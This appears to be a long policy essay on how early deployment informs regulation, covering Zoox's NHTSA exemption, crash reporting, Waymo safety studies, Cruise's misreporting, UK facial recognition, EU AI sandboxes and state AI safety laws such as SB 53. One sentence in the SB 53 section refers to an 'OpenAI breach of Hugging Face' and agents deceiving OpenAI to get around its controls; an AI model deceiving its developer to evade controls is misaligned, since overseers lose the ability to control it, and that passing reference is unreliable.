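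Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, does need an exemption from vehicle safety standards, because its vehicle has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. NHTSA let it run demonstration vehicles from August 2025, after what Claims Journal (2025) called a lengthy back-and-forth. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked the public whether to allow commercial use and on what conditions. On 31 July NHTSA (2026) granted an exemption from parts of eight standards, which lasts until 31 July 2028. The legal basis is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA will authorise operations in stages as the driving system matures. According to Carscoops (2026), which cites Reuters, Zoox must also file extra reports, and the government can withdraw the exemption over a serious safety problem.

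A waiver lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, compared with the 105 in its demonstration fleet. It is much better designed than the waivers OMB allows civilian agencies to grant themselves, because an outside body granted it after public comment, published its reasons and set an end date.

But the exemption gives NHTSA less control than it seems to. It concerns missing equipment, and Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA acknowledged in the ruling that its authority over autonomous vehicles is limited. The conditions on an exemption also bind only companies that apply for one. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and by September NHTSA was investigating, as Bode (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt.

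States add their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and the state's utilities commission decides who may carry paying passengers. Zoox still had to meet requirements in California and Nevada before charging for rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### The crash-reporting order

Most of the national evidence comes from a 2021 NHTSA order. It requires the companies it names, currently 106, to report crashes on public roads if an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current terms. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian,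 cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away.

The first version of the reporting rule required reports of almost any contact, and NHTSA received many reports of scrapes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined 736 driverless-system crashes and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 per cent of them to the police. In 2025 NHTSA narrowed the rule. A company no longer has to report damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle hit its car, unless the crash meets one of the more serious criteria. NHTSA says it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations, so four years of reports did improve the rule.

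The reports have two weaknesses. They contain no mileage, so they can't show how often a company's cars crash per mile, and the companies write the accounts themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 crashes from the federal files and sorted them with a language model that read the narratives. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events. Of the 512 narratives for crashes where the form named a police agency, at least 237 did not mention the police.

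### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Its own researchers made an early comparison in 2024, covering 7.1 million miles. Later that year, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re did a study using insurance claims, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports the IIHS study. Waymo also keeps a running tally on its website.

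| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early comparison, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes, corrected for crashes people did not report | 55% fewer police-reported crashes; 80% fewer with injuries | Waymo |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers in the same areas | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims | Waymo and Swiss Re |
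| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report | IIHS |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for the streets Waymo uses | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death | Waymo |

The studies use different baselines but have results in the same direction, so a single flawed assumption is unlikely to have produced them. Waymo raises the human crash rate on the assumption that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate on its website would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

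Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. They had only the companies' narratives to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, which makes them the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis improve on current traffic, but doesn't establish that robotaxis drive as well as a careful person.

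The IIHS figures provide almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but the researchers would have expected only about one in 50 million miles at the human rate. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

All four comparisons concern Waymo, and even the insurers' study relies on the company's mileage data. Nobody can make such comparisons for operators that publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues therefore recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report mileage by month and location.

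### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

The company met California's DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers the company hired to investigate concluded that its staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, had trouble with the internet connection, and did not then describe it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

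Federal penalties took much longer. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

The reporting order made the omission an offence, but the omission came to light because two regulators had received accounts of the same crash and talked to each other. A crash with a badly injured victim, witnesses and another driver is also the kind whose details are most likely to come out eventually. A company that gave a misleading account of a minor collision would run much less risk of being caught.

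### What the new federal rules take from the evidence

NHTSA is rewriting its standards in two quite different ways, and neither relies much on the crash-rate comparisons.

NHTSA has proposed removing requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed that a car with no manual controls need not have a brake pedal, though the car would still have to stop within the same distance as any other (Crowell & Moring (2026), *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*). Crash statistics aren't needed to justify this change, because a car without a driver has no use for a pedal. NHTSA has proposed similar changes for gear shifting, wipers and tyre placards, and in October it proposed new lighting specifications that include cyan lights for autonomous vehicles (Carter (2026), *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

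However, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once these changes are complete. In that case, companies like Zoox would no longer have to accept extra reporting or staged approval in return for permission.

NHTSA also wants to set its first standards for how an automated car behaves. According to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, there is no uniform way to assess that behavior, and the agency planned to start by asking for public comment in October 2026. It intends to identify "behavioral competencies" and measure them with objective, repeatable tests. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A three-year consortium with $5 million of federal money is supposed to gather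 data for the standards, but it began only in July 2026.

Real use has clearly influenced this project. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links it to cars that drove through construction zones at speed, failed to stop for school buses and got in the way of emergency crews. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles because of the construction zone problem and suspended its freeway service. But a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nothing, so companies would not have to report it under the crash-reporting order. This year NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. It learns of such events from complaints, news reports and its own investigations.

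The agency also refused to add mileage or independent verification of the reports to the order. It describes the order as an early warning of defects that was never designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says that verification would delay urgent information. This is a fair defence, since one school-bus failure is enough to show what a test should cover. But regulators will eventually need mileage from more than one company to know whether cars that pass the new tests crash less.

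NHTSA plans to write the order into regulation. Consumer Reports would presumably welcome this, since its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential. NHTSA proposed a more ambitious scheme in January 2025, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, which offered companies a route to exemptions in return for public reporting and independent safety assessments. Carmakers replied that the burden would outweigh the benefit, while the National Safety Council wanted the scheme to be compulsory. NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026, expecting "sparse participation". Companies had little reason to volunteer for scrutiny while they had easier ways to get their vehicles on the road.

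### Live facial recognition in the United Kingdom

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them and published an evaluation in July 2019.

Of the 42 matches analysed, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the software was right about eight and wrong about 14. So 19 per cent of the 42 matches were verified as correct. The true figure could be higher, because nobody checked the 20 people who were not stopped, but the software was wrong about nearly two-thirds of those who were.

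The police preferred to say that the system wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000. Both figures can be true. Suppose 10,000 people walk past, two of them on the watchlist, and the software flags those two and ten others. It has wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the people it scanned, but 83 per cent of its alerts are wrong. The force had not decided beforehand which figure it would use to judge success. Fussey and Murray also criticised the trials for concentrating on the technology and doing little to show whether it helped the police more than their ordinary methods. They thought a court might well find the deployments unlawful. In January 2020, six months after their report, the force announced that it would start using the technology operationally.

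That August, the Court of Appeal ruled against a different force, South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had brought the case after the force's cameras scanned him in Cardiff. The court held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not ban the technology, and it accepted that the use in Bridges's case had been proportionate.

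The police probably learned more from the ruling than from the trials. Forces rewrote their policies, and the College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022. The Metropolitan and South Wales forces had the National Physical Laboratory test their software. Its 2023 report found no significant difference by race or sex at the setting the police used, but more false matches of Black people at lower settings. An officer can therefore create a bias problem by lowering that one setting. Nobody had established this in three years of trials on the public, and any rule on the subject ought to take it into account.

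Use has grown greatly since then. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in 203 deployments and made 962 arrests. It reported 2,077 alerts and only ten false ones, far better than the trials by either measure. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but they justify continued monitoring. The force compiled these figures itself, and the arrest count does not show how many of those people officers would have found without the technology.

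The Home Office announced ten more camera vans for seven other forces in August 2025, and in January 2026 the government said it would raise the number to 50. In between, it opened a consultation on a dedicated law, which closed in February 2026. The consultation covered how serious a crime must be to justify the technology and whether a new body should oversee it. Until Parliament passes such a law, forces rely on their common law powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own policies. The government was buying equipment while asking the public what the limits should be, which made a decision to stop much less likely.

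### Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union

The European Union has tried to arrange early use of AI so that regulators can learn from it from the start. Its AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one *regulatory sandbox* for AI, alone or jointly with others. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016.

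Companies and public bodies developing an AI system can apply, and small firms get priority and usually pay nothing. The participant and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the tests, their duration and the safeguards. Nearly all of the Act still applies. Participants must protect people's safety and rights, and they remain liable for any damage. The main concession is that the authority will not fine them for breaching the Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. For some projects in the public interest, they may also reuse personal data that someone collected for another purpose, under strict conditions.

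At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned, which the company can use to help show that its product complies. The report is made public only if both the company and the authority agree. Each authority must also send a yearly report to the EU's AI Office and the board of national regulators, covering incidents, lessons and any recommendations for revising the Act. This gives legislators a regular way to get evidence, which the American reporting order does not.

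Probably only a few sandboxes are running specifically for the AI Act. Spain created the first and in 2025 chose 12 high-risk systems for it. That December it published guides to complying with the Act, based partly on its experience with the sandbox. France, Denmark and Luxembourg have sandboxes that accept AI projects, but those began under data protection law. Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox under the Act, and in May EU negotiators agreed to give them another year.

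There is little evidence that sandboxes teach regulators anything. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the British financial sandbox went on to raise about 15 per cent more capital, which suggests that taking part reassured investors. Firms also volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators mostly meet companies that are willing to be supervised.

### A test for whether early use teaches

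These cases suggest five questions to ask about any period of early use:

- Did someone set the question in advance, including what result would count as failure?
- Is there a baseline, meaning a measure of how people did the same job without the technology?
- Does some of the reporting come from a source that the user does not control?
- Will the results be published, bad ones included?
- Is there a date by which a named body must decide whether to stop, change or continue?

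| Case | Question in advance | Baseline | Independent reporting | Published results | Dated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Yes for finding defects, no for comparing safety | Only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage | Little; companies write the reports, though regulators can investigate | Monthly, with redactions | None for the technology |
| Zoox exemption | Whether the car is at least as safe overall | A car that meets every standard | NHTSA can demand more information | Reasons for the grant; later results uncertain | Expires 31 July 2028 |
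| London facial recognition trials | Mostly about accuracy | None from ordinary policing | Yes, the Essex observers | Yes | None |
| AI Act sandbox | In the agreed plan | Not required | The authority supervises | Annual reports; exit reports only by agreement | The plan has an end, but no decision on the law has to follow |

The London trials did well on independent reporting and publication, but the police went ahead six months later without having to answer the findings. If a decision had been due by a set date, the police could still have disagreed with Fussey and Murray, but someone would have had to explain why the results were good enough. Zoox's exemption, by contrast, has a firm end date, but NHTSA may change the standards before July 2028, and the exemption could lapse without anyone having to judge how the cars performed.

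Setting a question in advance helps people judge whether a trial succeeded, but some of the most useful lessons from early use answer questions nobody had thought to ask. Nobody at NHTSA, for example, set out to discover whether robotaxis stop for school buses. People therefore also need reports of unexpected events, including ones where nobody was hurt. This makes NHTSA's decision not to require near-miss reports a bigger loss than refusing to collect better accounts of scrapes would be.

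### Who bears the risk

Early use can produce a great deal of evidence and still be unfair to the people who become its subjects. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but the woman in San Francisco had not agreed to take part, and neither had the nine-year-old whom a Waymo car struck in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Early use also burdens firefighters. Morrison complained that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

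Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, and nobody asks them before licensing a human driver either. If Waymo's figures are right, pedestrians gain more than almost anyone, because its cars have had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure them than human drivers have. That is a strong reason to let Waymo continue, but it could not have justified the first million miles, when nobody knew how safe the cars were. It also gives no assurance to people near another company's cars, whose crash rate nobody can calculate.

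Facial recognition raises a harder problem, because avoiding the cameras can itself attract suspicion. The London police put up signs and handed out leaflets, but during one trial in east London officers stopped a man who had covered his face, and fined him after an argument. In February 2024 the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with a group that works against knife crime. Officers held him near London Bridge and asked for his fingerprints. A person who is wrongly matched has to prove who he is, while the public as a whole benefits from arrests.

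The AI Act goes furthest towards individual consent. Companies that test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox generally need participants' informed consent, and participants can withdraw. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would defeat the test, but the test must not then harm the people involved. For cars and street cameras, the practical substitute for individual consent is a decision by a body accountable to the people exposed, with compensation for anyone hurt.

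In August 2023, San Francisco officials, including the fire department, objected to letting Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours. The state commission approved it three to one, and the Cruise crash happened within two months. The Trump administration now wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules. In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO, an association of city transport officials, asks for the needs of cities and first responders to be considered. Depending on its scope, a national standard could take away the state permits that let California stop Cruise within three weeks of the crash, about eleven months before the federal fine.

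## How existing practice is written into law

Whoever writes a national standard for driverless cars will have to decide how much of what companies and states already do should become law. Existing practice gets into law in four main ways. Legislators can copy it into a statute (*codification*), refer to a standard that another body maintains, or use a *transition clause* to exempt systems already in use from a new rule. Courts also treat what an industry normally does as evidence of what it ought to do.

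### From safety frameworks to statutes

Company safety frameworks are the clearest case of codification in AI. Anthropic published the first, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted similar ones since. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require large developers to have one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires one from the companies that sign it.

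CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals: six state bills, the EU code's safety and security chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic published in 2025 to influence the state debates. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks they find. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures such as protecting model weights.

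California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, became the model for the other states. According to its text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. The main duties apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must describe how they approach ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using their own models internally.

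SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and safeguards but requires them to comply with what they have written. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so the state can now enforce promises that companies used to enforce on themselves. A company can still change its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The table shows what survived from California's earlier bill, SB 1047. The Illinois entries follow the engrossed bill, an official version from before the governor signed it.

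| Duty | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a model whose risk is too high | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, by the company's own judgment of acceptable risk |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
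| Outside review | Compulsory audits | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Start of the framework duty | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |

The three state laws that passed also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

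CSIS describes the shutdown duty as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and notes that the negotiators of the EU AI Act never considered anything like it. No company had promised it in the form the bill required, which covered copies and modified versions of a model. Audits had more support, but legislators in California and New York added audit requirements and then removed them, while Illinois kept its requirement.

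### Testing the claim that practice came first

Similar wording in a law and in company policies doesn't show who copied whom. Lawmakers may have followed the companies' example, companies may have lobbied for the content, or both may have drawn on the same source. Lawmakers may also have settled on the only text that could pass.

The best evidence that company practice influenced the law is that California's legislature acknowledged it. SB 53 includes a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, repeats the finding almost word for word. This is good evidence that New York copied California, but it does much less to show that New York's legislators examined company practice.

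Supporters of SB 53 argued that companies already did much of what the bill required. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, describing the bill's demands on large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying the law would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did.

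TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and several other trade groups opposed the bill, partly because a legal duty is more burdensome than the same conduct done voluntarily. It exposes companies to fines and a regulator's questions. The groups also disliked the prospect of 50 different state laws.

Industry pressure probably explains much of what was cut from SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lobbyists complained about early drafts to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and that late amendments reduced the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, loosened incident reporting and removed the audits. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, spent $200,000 lobbying on it. Wiener did not respond to a request for his correspondence with the industry, and the legislature refused to release it, so outsiders cannot tell which company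 wanted which change.

A change of a few words narrowed what developers must report under SB 53. An earlier draft would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights as soon as it happened. The final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, for example, physically hurt nobody, so SB 53 would probably require OpenAI to report such an event only if its agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

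New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) identifies the bill's ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" as a main difference from California's law. In December, days before Governor Kathy Hochul's deadline to sign or veto the bill, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had replaced the bill's text with California's. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source describing her message to legislators as "Take it or leave it."

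Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. They removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California's law match the original by about 95 per cent. But New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and put a new office in its financial regulator in charge of enforcement.

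It is hard to infer Hochul's motives from political money. A political committee with more than $100 million, partly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill. But Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, co-hosted a fundraiser that brought Hochul nearly $250,000. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The city's technology lobby, Tech:NYC (2025), welcomed the alignment with California, although Lapowsky's sources say it had preferred some of the original wording. Hochul therefore seems to have gone further than the local lobby asked.

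Shared sources also explain some of the similarity. CSIS calls the process "coevolution" and points out that the same people were involved in several of these efforts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report that California commissioned after the veto. OpenAI credits the idea of company frameworks to the evaluation group METR. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on the common elements of companies' policies.

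Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 limited what could pass in California. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener wrote SB 53 around the report. The politics differed in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as the first to require independent audits. The Daily Herald reports that legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also postponed the start by a year. So industry pressure doesn't always remove a duty, particularly when a leading company is willing to negotiate the details.

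This evidence suggests that company practice supplied the content of the laws, while industry pressure and the governors' vetoes limited their scope. California's law mostly explains New York's. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", and Arthur's model shows why one is plausible. Each state that adopts the same text makes it more attractive to the next, because companies can meet several laws with one document.

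The same could happen nationally. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify the state laws and then override them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding the states unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, which would also require companies to publish regular risk reports. Anthropic has published such reports since February. They may well be worth requiring, but a company gives up little by proposing a rule that it already follows and some competitors do not.

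### Separate documents for the law

Once the law requires a company to follow its own framework, it matters which document counts as that framework. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy.

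Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". The law does ensure this for the compliance framework, since a developer must publish its reason for any material change. Anthropic also explained its change to the voluntary policy, but SB 53 did not require it to, according to Anthropic's own division of the documents. The law still covers the voluntary policy in one way, by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

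Having two documents makes sense because a company that risked a fine for missing any goal would set easier goals, and because Anthropic wanted its policy to focus on a few central risks instead of every legal obligation. But the documents have also come to cover different risks. By July 2026, according to Anthropic, the compliance framework covered cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which have no thresholds in the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy has a threshold for AI that automates research, including AI development.

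OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both California's law and the EU code, and it sits alongside the company's older Preparedness Framework. It too covers harmful manipulation, a risk in the EU code but not in the state laws. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so European rules seem to have brought the subject back. The treatment of manipulation is thin so far. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it calls exploratory and expects to handle mostly by monitoring use after release.

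OpenAI also states in this legal document that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has reduced the risk. New York struck that kind of duty from its bill, and California never put it in SB 53. But because SB 53 penalises a company for departing from its own framework, California could in principle enforce this commitment. The case would be hard to prove, since OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable by a "holistic judgment". A prosecutor would probably need internal records showing that the company's advisers had found the risk too high.

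### Standards that other bodies maintain

A legislature can avoid writing its own technical rules by referring to existing ones. American AI bills that do this usually cite the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no pass mark. Another choice is ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

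Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares how five states refer to outside standards. California and New York ask large developers how they incorporate national and international standards, without requiring them to follow any. Montana requires those who use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that takes outside standards into account. Colorado's original AI Act required a similar risk programme and gave a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised standard. A state working group later proposed removing the references to standards.

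Texas offers only the defence. Its law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with certain harmful aims, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's latest profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

This approach gives companies a reason to adopt good practice before anyone sues them, and the legislature doesn't have to guess at technical details. Its weakness is that NIST wrote the framework as advice, with no pass mark, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company "substantially complies" and a court would have to choose between them.

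Because Texas refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, the defence there changes whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote in Texas. That keeps the law current but also exposes it to federal politics. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A legislature that refers to a dated version keeps control but has to amend the law to adopt a newer one. A pending New York bill on automated decisions would take a middle course by letting the state attorney general designate other acceptable standards.

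The EU code of practice works partly in this way. The AI Act imposes four broad duties on providers of the most capable models, and providers can sign the code to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice* (2025), and the final version is dated 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to sign, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties. Meta must still obey the Act and show that it complies in another way.

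For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relies on technical standards from European standards bodies. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies fell behind schedule, which became one of the main arguments for postponing the duties for these systems.

### Systems already in use

Article 111 of the AI Act decides what happens to AI that was on the market before the rules applied. The original dates were these:

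| What was already in use | Cut-off date | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in private use | 2 August 2026 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

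The Act's bans, including those on certain kinds of social scoring, have no such exemption and have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

The clause matters little for general-purpose models because developers replace them so quickly, but high-risk systems can last much longer. Suppose a company sold a tool for ranking job applicants a month before the cut-off. It would never have to meet the high-risk requirements as long as it left the tool's design alone, while a competitor that started a month later would have to meet them all. If the first company later discovered that its tool treated older applicants unfairly, and fixing this required a significant redesign, the fix would end the exemption.

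There is a fair case for some protection, because companies and public bodies bought these systems lawfully, and withdrawing them all on one day could interrupt services that people need. A fixed date, like the one for public authorities, meets that concern and still ends the exemption. The exemption for private users has no end date, a defect it shares with open-ended waivers.

The EU then delayed the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they begin once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by a set deadline at the latest. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates instead. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

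The Commission's proposal also moved the cut-off in Article 111 to match the new start. On that basis, the delay gives companies 16 extra months and exempts every high-risk system that reaches the market in that time. Private users can keep the exemption indefinitely. Fixed dates are still better than the Commission's first idea, under which slow standards bodies could have prolonged the wait.

American state laws have a similar effect without a separate clause. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so models released before 2026 need none. New York moved its start date to January 2027 and Illinois to 2028, but large developers must already comply in California, so the delays mainly postpone the duties these states add to California's, which in Illinois are the audits.

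### Custom as evidence in court

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owners of the *Hooper* and *Montrose* could argue that they had followed the usual practice in their business.

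Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tug owners in 1932. He accepted that there was no general custom of supplying radios, and that an industry's usual practice is normally what reasonable care requires. But he held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must have the last word. A radio was cheap and worked, and it would have kept the tugs in port.

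Custom is therefore useful evidence for either side, but it does not settle a case. It can count against a developer that skips a test its rivals run. But a developer cannot excuse its failure to take a cheap precaution that would have prevented an injury by showing that its rivals don't take it either. Fryc cites a South Carolina ruling that evidence of industry standards is "often highly probative", and a federal ruling that advisory guidelines can help to define reasonable care, "while not conclusive".

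Fryc also suggests that following a widely adopted standard can decide most strict liability cases, where the question is whether a product was defective, not whether its maker was careless. That is probably too strong, since most states treat industry standards in such cases as evidence, and some don't admit them at all. He also lists cases where courts considering punitive damages did not accept a manufacturer's compliance with industry standards as proof of good faith. In one, the company knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned its customers.

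Few AI cases have reached the question of what a careful developer would have done. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

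In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot drove through a T-junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Her family's lawyers argued that Tesla had designed the feature for highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. General Motors already restricted its comparable system to mapped highways, so a more cautious design was feasible. It is unclear from the verdict whether the jury relied on that comparison.

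Courts have been firmest about lawyers who file briefs with citations that a chatbot invented. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because most of the quotations in his opening brief were false. He said he had not known that the tool could invent quotations. The court held that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, whatever produced it. The ruling concerned professional duties, not negligence, but its reasoning resembles Hand's because widespread use of a new tool did not lower the standard.

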